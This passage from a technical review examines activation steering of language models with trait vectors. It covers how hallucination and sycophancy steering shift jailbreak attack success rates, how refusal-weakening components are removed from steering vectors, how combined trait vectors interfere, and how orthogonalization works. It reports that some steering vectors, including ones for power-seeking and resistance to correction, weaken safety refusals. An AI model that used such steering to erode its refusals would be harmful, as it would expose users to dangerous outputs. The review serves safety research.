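They fine-tuned three models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination while adding that trait's direction, with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. A coefficient of 0 is ordinary fine-tuning. After training, they removed the direction and gave each model harmful requests from the HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest benchmarks. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench, which is the percentage of harmful requests that succeed. The last column shows how strongly the model still expressed the trait at a coefficient of 3.

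| Trait | Model | Attack success at 0 | Attack success at 3 | Trait expression at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

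Steering with the hallucination direction made all three models much more likely to refuse harmful requests, while they still hallucinated heavily. Most of the change in refusal came at coefficients of 1.25 or less, where trait expression was still above 96 per cent. In Llama, attack success fell to a minimum of 14.5 per cent at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose.

The usual checks would not have revealed these changes in other behaviors. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering coefficients, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly.

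StrongREJECT followed the same downward trend as HarmBench, but XSTest did not. With the hallucination direction, the share of unsafe XSTest prompts answered leveled off at about 25 to 30 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and 37 to 43 per cent for the larger one, while the other two measures approached zero.

The sycophancy direction suppressed its own trait more in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, but it changed refusal much less, and whether refusal rose or fell depended on the benchmark. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose, while unsafe answers on XSTest fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench ended where it started and the StrongREJECT score fell from 67 to 61 per cent, but unsafe answers on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent.

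Tang and colleagues suggest that trait directions may be partly entangled with refusal. Their other explanation for the hallucination results is that training on hallucination examples seems to have weakened refusal, and preventative steering may just have limited this damage. The hallucination direction would then not need to overlap with a refusal direction. At a coefficient of 0, attack success was far higher in models trained on hallucination examples than in those trained on sycophancy examples: 61% versus 8% in Llama, 72% versus 20% in Qwen2.5-7B, and 91% versus 48% in Qwen2.5-14B.

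The results in *SteeringSafety* fit this explanation, since steering against hallucination changed refusal by only 0.8 points in models that had not gone through such training. The comparison is loose because the directions came from different data and the attack success rates started below 5 per cent, leaving almost no room for improvement. But the results show no sign of a strong general link between hallucination and refusal.

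A ceiling on the trait score may also exaggerate the contrast. Fine-tuning raised trait expression to between 89 and 100 per cent. At that level, a model's tendency to hallucinate could fall considerably with little change in the score, because the model would still invent something in nearly every test answer. The finding that the direction acts on refusal "more strongly than on hallucination itself" compares two scales that may respond quite differently.

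Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. One is to add the hallucination direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, and measure refusal. Tang and colleagues steered the original models by subtracting the trait directions, but measured only trait expression and coherence. The other is to add a random direction of the same length during fine-tuning. If the random direction protected refusal equally well, what the hallucination direction represents would not explain the effect.

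Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The sycophancy results are the most affected, since a change such as Llama's rise from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent could easily be noise. Noise is less of a concern for hallucination, where attack success fell by 39 to 85 points in all three models. For Qwen2.5-14B, Tang and colleagues chose the steering layers by scaling up those of the smaller model without testing alternatives, so the results may not show what the best layer would do.

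### Removing the part that weakens refusal

If one component of a trait direction produces the trait and another weakens refusal, researchers should be able to remove the second and keep the first. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried this with directions for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They built the directions from contrasting prompt pairs, as in the persona-vector method, and steered finished models without fine-tuning them.

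Removing the steering vector's overlap with an extracted refusal direction helped only modestly. This was despite earlier work by the same researchers, which found that a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicts how much it weakens safety.

Li and Kasneci therefore searched for a better direction to remove. For a steering vector $v$ and a candidate direction $r$ of length one, the corrected vector is

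$$v^* = v - (r \cdot v)\,r$$

which they then rescale to the original length of $v$. An optimizer adjusts $r$ so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one. It must also keep the model's output on trait-related prompts close to what the original vector produces, and avoid making the model refuse harmless requests more often.

The table shows the average attack success rate across the three behaviors and seven test conditions, at a steering coefficient of 1.

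| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors largely kept their intended effects. On average, their effect on the target behavior was 105 per cent of the original vectors' effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113 per cent in Llama and 88 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. The correction also worked against kinds of attack not used in the optimization. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most about 4 points, on a set of borderline prompts.

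Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector's harm to safety is largely separable from its usefulness. The practical result is strong, but the separation may be less complete than this suggests. Steering with $v^*$ leaves the projection onto $r$ unchanged at the steered layer. If nothing left in $v^*$ affected refusal, attack success should return to the unsteered level. In both Qwen models it fell below that level, so the remainder still affects refusal, but now in the desired direction.

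Their controls also support this. When they dropped the requirement to preserve the steering effect for corrigibility in Llama, the corrected vector lowered the behavior score by 1.34 points on a 10-point scale, whereas the original vector had raised it by 1.68. Without the limit on false refusals, the refusal rate on harmless requests was 13.2 points higher. They acknowledge that the component they remove is "tightly entangled" with the other two. The optimizer finds a useful way to separate the components, but they may not be naturally distinct.

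Overlap with a single refusal direction is also not enough to explain the damage in Llama. The projection arithmetic predicts opposite shifts for positive and negative coefficients. The Qwen models roughly matched this prediction, with attack success mostly rising under positive steering and falling under negative steering. In Llama, attack success often rose under both. In one of the seven test conditions, it rose by 36.7 points at a coefficient of 1.5 and by 13.2 points at −1.5.

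Li and Kasneci compared the learned directions for their three behaviors to find out whether different traits weaken refusal through the same component. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 and were highest between corrigibility and self-awareness. Some of this similarity may come from the method, since the optimizer used the same harmful requests each time. Comparing two directions learned separately for the same behavior would show how much similarity to expect.

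A transfer test gives more direct evidence. Li and Kasneci averaged the three learned directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that they had not used to learn those directions. The original sycophancy vector raised attack success in Qwen2.5-7B by 10.6 points. Removing the average direction reduced the increase to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned specifically for sycophancy brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Sycophancy therefore seems to share part of its effect on refusal with the other three behaviors, but a single correction for all traits would leave much of the increase in attack success.

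The original sycophancy vector raised the sycophancy score by only 0.047 points out of 10, so its side effect on refusal was much easier to detect than its intended effect. A vector for shorter answers also raised attack success, by 8 points, although brevity has no obvious connection to safety. A component that several steering vectors share may therefore have little to do with what their traits mean.

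This method would be harder to extend to side effects on other traits. Models usually begin a refusal with recognizable words, so Li and Kasneci could track the probability of a short list of words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens of an answer. A researcher who wants to reduce sycophancy without making the model colder has no such list for warmth, so they would need another measure that an optimizer can use.

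## What happens when several directions are added together

The interventions described so far add one direction at a time, but making a model both funnier and less sycophantic requires combining two, usually by adding a multiple of each to the same activation. The combined vector may change both traits more than intended, only one of them, or neither, depending on the lengths of the two directions and the cosine between them.

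### The arithmetic of a sum

Let $a$ and $b$ be trait directions of length one with cosine $r$. Steering toward both with a coefficient of 1 adds $a + b$ to the activation. This shifts the projection onto $a$ by

$$(a + b)\cdot a = 1 + r$$

and shifts the projection onto $b$ by the same amount. The added vector has length

$$\lVert a + b \rVert = \sqrt{2 + 2r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, each reading rises by 1.5 instead of 1. This reinforcement makes the steering stronger than expected from the coefficients. If $r$ is −0.5, each reading rises by only 0.5, because part of each direction cancels part of the other.

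Subtracting a direction reverses the sign of $r$, so steering toward $a$ and away from $b$ by adding $a - b$ raises the reading on $a$ by $1 - r$ and lowers the reading on $b$ by the same amount. Cancellation is worst when someone wants one of two similar traits without the other, such as humor without sarcasm. If the cosine between them is 0.87, each reading changes by only 13 per cent of the intended amount. Multiplying both coefficients by 7.7 restores the full change, but the added vector is then 3.9 times as long as $a$ alone, and heavier steering tends to make a model's text less coherent.

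Trait vectors usually keep the lengths they had when extracted, so equal coefficients don't mean equal pushes. If two vectors have lengths $A$ and $B$ and cosine $r$, adding them shifts their readings by $A + rB$ and $B + rA$. With lengths of 10 and 2 and a cosine of −0.4, the reading for the longer vector rises by 9.2 and the reading for the shorter one falls by 2, so steering toward both traits pushes the model away from the shorter vector's trait.

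A longer vector can also dominate a shorter one when the two are perpendicular. Each layer rescales the activation it reads to a standard size, so adding a long vector shrinks everything else in the activation, including the shorter vector.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models with Internal Activations*, derive a formal prediction from similar assumptions. They add one trait vector with a coefficient of 1 and a second with a coefficient $\lambda$, and assume that trait scores respond almost linearly to small amounts of steering. Their theorem implies that the model can express both traits if $r$ is zero or positive and $\lambda$ is at least about $1 - r$. If $r$ is negative, no value of $\lambda$ lets it express both.

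Suppose two trait vectors of equal length have cosine $r$ and are added with coefficients 1 and $\lambda$. In units of that length, the projections onto the two trait directions shift by $1 + \lambda r$ and $\lambda + r$. When $r$ is negative, any positive $\lambda$ shifts the first trait less than its own vector would alone. But this trade-off depends on holding the first coefficient at 1. At a cosine of −0.5, raising both coefficients from 1 to 2 gives each trait the full shift it would get from its own vector alone. Whether the model still produces sensible text with the larger vector has to be tested, since a theorem about small pushes can't settle it.

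### All 171 pairs of 19 traits

In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest test of pairs. They used seven traits from the original persona-vector work (including evil, sycophancy and hallucination), seven others (such as anger, sarcasm and hyperbole), and the Big Five. For every pair, they added both vectors at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, each with a coefficient of 2.5, the largest they had used for single traits. A judge model rated both traits from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared each rating with the trait's score when it was steered alone.

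| Label | Criterion | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points | 64 |
| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50, and the other falls by more than 20 points | 67 |
| Destructive | Both traits fall by more than 20 points | 40 |

At this strength, then, 107 of the 171 pairs lost a substantial part of at least one trait.

The outcome depended strongly on how the model scores on the traits without steering. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. They call it "steerable" if it starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. Of the 19 traits, 3 were natural and 16 were steerable. The last column below is the sum of the two trait scores under joint steering, so its maximum is 200.

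| Type of pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

All 40 destructive pairs combined two steerable traits, which the model does not strongly express by default. When a steerable trait was paired with a natural one, which the model does strongly express by default, the worst outcome was that the natural trait persisted and the steerable one faded. Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors.

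A simpler way to see the asymmetry is that the model shows a natural trait even without its vector, so the partner's vector would have to suppress that trait to remove it, while a steerable trait disappears as soon as its own vector stops working. The pattern is too lopsided to be chance, but the evidence is narrow, since the same three natural traits account for all 51 pairs that contain one.

The destructive pairs have the highest average cosine of the three groups, at 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones, so cancellation between opposing directions doesn't explain them. The theorem from Ma and colleagues would suggest the opposite pattern, though it covers only small pushes. Some pairs may fail because their traits are hard to combine in one answer, as with evil and sycophancy, but that doesn't explain the failures of evil with anger and evil with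 sarcasm.

Many of these pairs may be steered too hard. If two directions have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.24, and each is added with a coefficient of 2.5, the reading for each trait rises as much as it would if that trait were steered alone with a coefficient of 3.1. The combined vector is as long as a single direction with a coefficient of 3.9. Both of these equivalent coefficients are well beyond the range that Zeng and colleagues tested for single traits. Reinforcement could therefore destroy both traits by pushing them past the point where Bas and Novak found that trait scores peak.

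The published results can't settle this because they include no coherence ratings for the pairs. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran no controls with random vectors of matching length. Adding a random vector to each trait vector would show how much trait expression falls just because the combined vector is longer. If random vectors reduced expression as much as real trait vectors did, overlap between traits would explain little of the drop.

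The criteria for the labels also don't cover every case. A trait that scores 45 alone and 44 in a pair falls by only one point but is below the minimum of 50, so the pair may fit none of the three definitions. Yet all 171 pairs have a label. Constructive pairs have an average combined score of 106.1, or about 103 without the three natural pairs. The criterion requires a combined score of at least 100, so almost all of the other 61 pairs would need both traits barely above 50. It seems more likely that some pairs of weakly expressed traits were labeled constructive because neither trait fell much. In that case, fewer than 64 pairs expressed both traits well.

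The baseline is also ambiguous. Zeng and colleagues compare each trait's score under joint steering with its "single-trait maximum". If this means the best score at any layer, a trait that works best at layer 25 would score lower at layer 20 even when steered alone. They report that layer 20 was near-optimal for nearly all traits, which limits the problem.

The study covers one model, one layer and one strength. It has only one result per pair, so it gives no estimate of how many labels would change in a second run. It shows that sums at maximum strength often fail in Qwen3-8B, but it provides much less evidence about gentler steering.

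### More traits, and how to scale them

The arithmetic extends to any number of traits. If $n$ directions of length one all have cosine $r$ with one another, their sum shifts each reading by $1 + (n-1)r$ and has length

$$\sqrt{n + n(n-1)r}$$

When perpendicular directions of equal length are added, each trait gets its full push, but the length of the sum grows with the square root of the number of traits, so four traits make it twice as long as one. Keeping the total length constant reduces each trait's push to 71 per cent for two traits and 50 per cent for four. Averaging the vectors reduces it further, to 50 per cent for two traits and 25 per cent for four.

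Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, 2026) tested combinations of up to four vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their 36 vectors represent writing preferences, such as sarcasm, a formal tone, emojis and rhyme, so most are closer to style than to character. For each vector, they first searched for the layer and coefficient that gave the strongest expression while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

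They then steered with two vectors at once. In the "separate layers" method, each vector keeps its own layer and coefficient, but if both would use the same layer, one vector moves down a layer. "Tuned mean" multiplies each vector by its own coefficient and averages the results. "Unit norm" scales every vector to length one, averages them and multiplies the average by one shared coefficient. The table shows scores from 0 to 100.

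| Model | Method | Average trait score | Change from single steering | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Separate layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen | Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen | Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen | Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Separate layers | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama | Tuned mean | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama | Unit norm, layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
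| Llama | Unit norm, layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost a good deal of trait expression, including one that removes the overlap between the vectors before adding them. The separate-layer method had low coherence because the search had already pushed many single vectors close to the point where the text begins to break down, and adding a second vector at full strength takes the model past that point.

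The unit-norm method keeps the text far more coherent, probably in part because it steers less. Subbiah and colleagues set the shared coefficient to twice the average length of the trait vectors at that layer. Averaging two vectors halves this, so each trait gets a push about as long as one ordinary trait vector, or a coefficient of roughly 1. The search for single-vector coefficients started with whole numbers from 1 to 5. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of scaling and steering strength. In Qwen at layer 20, the unit-norm method had the highest trait score and acceptable coherence, but its lead in trait score over the separate-layers method is within the margin of error.

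Small differences between the tuned mean and separate layers are also hard to interpret because the methods are identical whenever the two traits have different best layers.

The traits were not expressed equally even when their vectors had the same length. With the unit-norm method at layer 20 in Qwen, the two traits averaged 63.0 and 49.7. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that this kind of imbalance is more prominent when all vectors have the same length. Their Llama results don't support that, since the largest gap, 61.9 against 42.8, came from the tuned mean. A vector's length is only one influence on how strongly its trait appears, because some traits need stronger steering than others and some hardly respond at all.

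To test more traits, Subbiah and colleagues had the models write emails and summaries, and GPT-4o rated how well each text matched the chosen preferences on a scale from −2 to 2. Scores fell for every method as the researchers added vectors, and with four vectors most methods scored around zero or below. The benchmark groups its preferences into sets of four that are meant to be complementary, so contradictory preferences are unlikely to be the main cause.

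The unit-norm method produced more coherent output as the number of traits grew. This is expected if the directions are nearly perpendicular, because the average of four such vectors is half as long as each of them and gives each trait a quarter of the push it would get alone. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the shared coefficient probably has to rise with the number of traits. Keeping each trait's push constant would require a coefficient proportional to $n$. The added vector would then grow with the square root of $n$, so coherence should suffer again at some point.

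The near-zero scores shouldn't be attributed entirely to combining vectors, because many single vectors also worked less well on these tasks than on the short questions used to extract them, especially for summaries. The decline in scores from one trait to four is better evidence of interference than the score at four traits.

### One merged vector or separate injections

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots used a different layer for each trait as early as 2024, in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about agreeableness, opposition to immigration, wealth-seeking, political sycophancy and myopia (preferring a smaller reward sooner to a larger one later). They scored each behavior by the share of answers that matched it.

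The first approach was to merge all five vectors into one. The merged vector was either their sum or their mean, calculated with or without each vector's own tuned coefficient, and it was either added or subtracted, which gave eight versions. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking lost most of its effect, and the answers about immigration generally moved the wrong way. Some versions made the model choose the same option, such as "A", more than 95 per cent of the time.

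The researchers then injected the vectors separately, one at each layer from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking now responded about as well as when steered alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded less reliably, and agreeableness moved in the wrong direction at small coefficients. Sycophancy did not respond, but it had barely responded when steered alone either. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell by only a couple of percentage points at coefficients of 1 and −1.

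Van der Weij and colleagues suggest that vectors disturb one another less when they are added at different layers. By layer 15, the residual stream contains all five vectors, along with anything the layers in between have computed from them, so any advantage must come from those layers acting on one vector before the next is added. Each later vector is also added to activations that differ from those it was derived from, which is why some methods retrain later directions on activations that already include the earlier steering.

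In their 2024 comparison, Van der Weij and colleagues also gave separate injection a better chance of performing well. They tried 81 shared coefficients between −2 and 2 for it, but tested each merged vector at one fixed strength.

A newer comparison is less favorable to separate layers. In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B with two groups of traits. One group contained evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and the other contained four traits related to AI risk, including power-seeking and resistance to correction. They tested persona vectors and vectors learned by an optimizer, and measured how steeply each trait score rose with the steering coefficient. Applying the vectors at separate layers gave a steeper slope than using one merged vector in 17 of 28 cases. Separate layers were steeper in 11 of 14 cases in Llama, but the merged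 vector was steeper in 8 of 14 in Mistral.

Injecting the vectors at separate layers had a large advantage for sycophancy in Llama. With persona vectors, the slope was 0.222 for separate layers and 0.034 for the merged vector. In Mistral, however, injecting the optimized vectors separately gave hallucination a slope of −0.462, so steering toward hallucination reduced it. The merged vector gave a slope of 0.515.

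Averaging puts the merged vectors at a disadvantage in this test. If the directions are perpendicular, a merged vector gives each trait only a third or a quarter of the push that separate injection gives it at the same coefficient, so the slope should be flatter even if the traits don't interfere. In Llama, part of the benefit of using separate layers may therefore come from the stronger push. The Mistral results are harder to explain this way, because the merged vector often did better with a weaker push.

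### When addition is predictable

*PERSONA* reaches a much more optimistic conclusion than these studies. It describes Big Five directions as an algebra in which adding vectors predictably combines traits and subtracting them predictably suppresses traits. Most of its evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 20.

One test used a standard Big Five questionnaire, with each item rewritten as an everyday situation. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Subtracting "solitary" from "outgoing" raised extraversion more than "outgoing" alone did. This last result is predictable because the two directions are near-opposites, so subtracting one is almost the same as adding more of the other. A larger coefficient for "outgoing" might have had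 the same effect.

The most precise test adds the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", each with a coefficient of 1. The table shows trait scores from 0 to 100. It includes carelessness, which neither vector targets but whose direction overlaps with the one for nervousness.

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive only | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
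| Nervous only | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Both target traits kept almost all of their strength. The side effects on carelessness also added up. One vector raised the score by 0.7 points and the other by 7.7, which, added to the baseline of 2.8, gives exactly the measured 11.2. The exact match is probably partly luck, since repeated measurements elsewhere in the paper have margins of error of about one point, but the result is close to additive on all three scores.

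Another test holds "outgoing" at a coefficient of 1 and varies "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points, and the pattern was the same at five neighboring layers. *PERSONA* treats this as causal evidence that the two traits are independent. The test is weak because agreeableness, the trait that the "compassionate" vector targets, was already about 91 at a coefficient of 0. Raising the coefficient to 1 added only about 5 points, so a small effect on another trait is not surprising.

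These results differ from the failures above at least partly because the test conditions differ.

| | *PERSONA* | Zeng and colleagues | Subbiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Ten poles of the Big Five | 19 character and style traits | 36 writing preferences |
| Combinations | A few selected pairs | All 171 pairs | Two to four vectors |
| Coefficients | Mostly 1, at most 2 | 2.5 for each vector | Tuned for strong expression, or one shared value |
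| Outcome | Nearly additive | 64 pairs constructive | Expression falls with each added vector |

Steering strength is probably the most important difference between the studies. The nervousness score is 45.6 at a coefficient of 1 and 96.8 at 2, so the additive result comes from a range where the score can still rise a lot. Zeng and colleagues worked at the top of their range. Under their criteria, inventive and nervous would not qualify as a constructive pair, because nervousness stays below 50, even though the vectors barely interfere. Coefficients from different models are only roughly comparable, but neither study rescales its extracted vectors.

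*PERSONA* also uses "inventive" because its direction overlaps little with "nervous" or "careless". Other pairs in the same set overlap heavily, with cosines of 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.714 between "calm" and "careless". Adding "calm" and "careless" at equal lengths should leave only 29 per cent of the push along each direction, and subtracting "dependable" from "calm" only 25 per cent. The controlled additions don't include pairs like these, which would be a much stricter test of the vector algebra.

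The paper's largest experiment combines several vectors in conversation. Before each reply, the model predicts a coefficient for every Big Five trait, and the method adds up the vectors whose coefficients are large enough. A judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73 to 91 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. This suggests that the combined steering was useful overall, but it doesn't measure whether each intended trait appeared.

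It is also unclear how strong that steering was. The main text describes adding the vectors at their original lengths, but an appendix describes scaling them to length one first. In the same model and at the same layer, Subbiah and colleagues extracted vectors with an average length of about 29. If the vectors were scaled, the maximum coefficient of 2 would make them only about 7 per cent as long as a typical unscaled vector, so they could cause little interference.

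Rerunning all 171 pairs at coefficients between 0.5 and 2.5, with coherence ratings and random vectors for comparison, would show where addition stops being predictable. If pairs with large positive cosines failed at lower coefficients than perpendicular pairs, that would support the idea that they reinforce each other enough to push the combined steering past the strength at which its effect peaks.

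## Removing the overlap with linear algebra

One remedy for overlapping trait directions is orthogonalization, which changes the directions until they are perpendicular. It needs only the directions themselves, so it takes almost no computation. However, it turns at least one direction away from where it originally pointed, and a direction that turns far enough may no longer represent its trait.

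### Subtracting a projection

The simplest procedure is the subtraction that Li and Kasneci used to protect refusal. It removes from one direction its projection onto another, which stays as it is. For a sycophancy direction $a$ and a humor direction $b$, both of length one, the new humor direction is

$$b' = b - (a \cdot b)\,a$$

With a cosine of 0.6, as in the earlier example, we can write the directions as $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $b' = (0, 0.8)$, or $(0, 1)$ after rescaling to length one. Steering with the new humor direction leaves the sycophancy reading unchanged. The new direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the original humor direction, so it is turned by about 37 degrees.

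Removing the overlap doesn't fully separate the two traits. Steering sycophancy no longer changes the reading along the new humor direction, but it still raises the reading along the original one by 0.6 for every unit of steering. The formula can't determine which direction better represents humor, because that depends on how the model behaves.

The Gram-Schmidt procedure repeats the subtraction for any number of directions. Torun (2025), in *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification*, a paper on quantum physics, gives it as

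$$u_j = a_j - \sum_{i<j} (a_j \cdot e_i)\,e_i, \qquad e_j = \frac{u_j}{\lVert u_j \rVert}$$

Here $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the original directions in some chosen order, and $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are the perpendicular ones. The first direction doesn't change, and each later one loses everything it shares with those before it. If five directions all have a cosine of 0.6 with one another, the new directions have cosines of 1, 0.80, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.70 with their originals. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026), which considers the procedure for vectors that represent narratives, objects that this bias toward earlier directions is arbitrary.

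The order in which Gram-Schmidt processes the directions can determine which trait responds more to steering. Suppose a researcher tries to make a model funnier and less sycophantic by adding the humor direction and subtracting the sycophancy direction, each with a coefficient of 1. If sycophancy came first, the reading along the original sycophancy direction falls by 1, but the reading along the original humor direction rises by only 0.2. If humor came first, the humor reading rises by 1 and the sycophancy reading falls by only 0.2.

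### Turning every direction equally

Symmetric orthogonalization, which Per-Olov Löwdin developed and quantum chemists use widely, avoids the choice of order. Its formula is

$$E = A\,G^{-1/2}, \qquad G = A^{\top}A$$

The columns of $A$ are the original directions, the columns of $E$ are the new ones, and $G$ is the matrix of pairwise cosines that also gives the effective rank. To compute $G^{-1/2}$, one keeps the eigenvectors of $G$ and replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda$ with $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. For two directions with a cosine of 0.6, the new directions are

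$$e_a = 1.19\,a - 0.40\,b, \qquad e_b = 1.19\,b - 0.40\,a$$

The original directions are 53 degrees apart, and the procedure rotates each one about 18 degrees away from the other to make them perpendicular. Each new direction has a cosine of 0.95 with its original. The order of the two traits doesn't affect the result, which is also why *LOCU* (2026) uses the procedure to combine several constraints when training a model.

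Torun notes that, of all perpendicular sets, the Löwdin directions have the smallest sum of squared distances from the originals. In this example the sum is 0.21, compared with 0.40 for Gram-Schmidt. With five directions whose pairwise cosines are all 0.6, each Löwdin direction has a cosine of 0.87 with its original.

*The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* points out that one trait's direction can change more than the others even when the total change is small. For example, if one direction has a cosine of 0.5 with each of three mutually perpendicular directions, its adjusted version has a cosine of 0.87 with the original, compared with 0.96 for each of the other three. Each trait's result also depends on which other traits are included, because adding a trait can turn every direction it overlaps with. Gram-Schmidt leaves the earlier results unchanged if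 the new trait goes last.

When two traits are steered equally hard, the Löwdin procedure changes the length of the combined steering vector but not its direction. The sum $a + b$ has length 1.79 and $e_a + e_b$ has length 1.41, so multiplying both original coefficients by 0.79 would have the same effect. When the researcher adds humor and subtracts sycophancy, the length is 0.89 with the original vectors and again 1.41 with the new ones. An experiment that compares the original and new vectors at equal coefficients therefore compares only steering strengths. The procedure does change the direction when the coefficients differ in size, or when there are more than two traits with unequal cosines.

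### Removing only part of the overlap

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, applied both procedures to directions for the Big Five traits, along with three milder versions. One subtracts only a fraction $\beta$ of the projection,

$$b' = b - \beta\,(a \cdot b)\,a$$

and only for pairs whose absolute cosine exceeds a threshold. A thresholded version subtracts the full projection from those pairs and leaves the others alone. The third is a softened form of Löwdin's formula,

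$$E = A\,\big((1-\gamma)\,G + \gamma I\big)^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ lies between 0 (the full procedure) and 1 (no change). The table compares the procedures on the example with a cosine of 0.6.

| Procedure | Sycophancy: cosine with original | Humor: cosine with original | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Half of the projection subtracted from humor | 1 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
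| Soft Löwdin, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Gram-Schmidt, sycophancy first | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Löwdin | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

A threshold keeps small overlaps from distorting the directions, but it treats cosines of 0.49 and 0.51 very differently. Nghiem and colleagues found that rewording the prompts can noticeably change an extracted direction, so a pair near the threshold might fall on either side of it depending on the wording.

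Bhandari and colleagues report how each version changed their directions in Llama-3-8B. They set both the threshold and $\beta$ to 0.5. "Signal retained" is relative to the original direction and appears to be the cosine with it.

| Procedure | Largest remaining cosine (absolute) | Signal retained |
|---|---|---|
| Gram-Schmidt | 0.00 | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| Löwdin | 0.00 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Soft Löwdin | 0.00 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
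| Full subtraction above threshold | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| Half subtraction above threshold | 0.53 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

They consider half subtraction the best compromise and attribute the poor result of Gram-Schmidt to the order of the traits. But order can't explain a value of −1.00, because each Gram-Schmidt direction has a positive cosine with its original whatever the order. A sign error seems more likely, since software for QR decomposition, a standard way to compute the same directions, often returns some of them reversed. A sign error would also explain why steering toward conscientiousness gave conscientiousness scores 3 points lower than steering away from it, on a 1-to-5 scale.

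The soft Löwdin result is also odd. Any noticeable value of $\gamma$ should leave some overlap, so a remaining cosine of zero suggests that $\gamma$ was almost zero and that the test repeated the full procedure. The table is therefore little help in judging soft Löwdin. Even the perpendicular directions continued to affect one another's traits in the model's answers.

### Trait coordinates

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, keep the original directions and describe the activation differently. Any activation $h$ can be split into

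$$h = z_a\,a + z_b\,b + r$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to both trait directions. The numbers $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the trait coordinates, the amounts of each direction needed to rebuild the part of $h$ that lies in their span.

Coordinates differ from projections whenever the directions overlap. Suppose $h = 5a$, so that the activation contains sycophancy and no humor. Its projections are 5 onto sycophancy and 3 onto humor, because 0.6 of the sycophancy direction lies along the humor direction. Its coordinates are 5 and 0. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the projections and $c$ is the cosine, the coordinates are

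$$z_a = \frac{p_a - c\,p_b}{1 - c^2}, \qquad z_b = \frac{p_b - c\,p_a}{1 - c^2}$$

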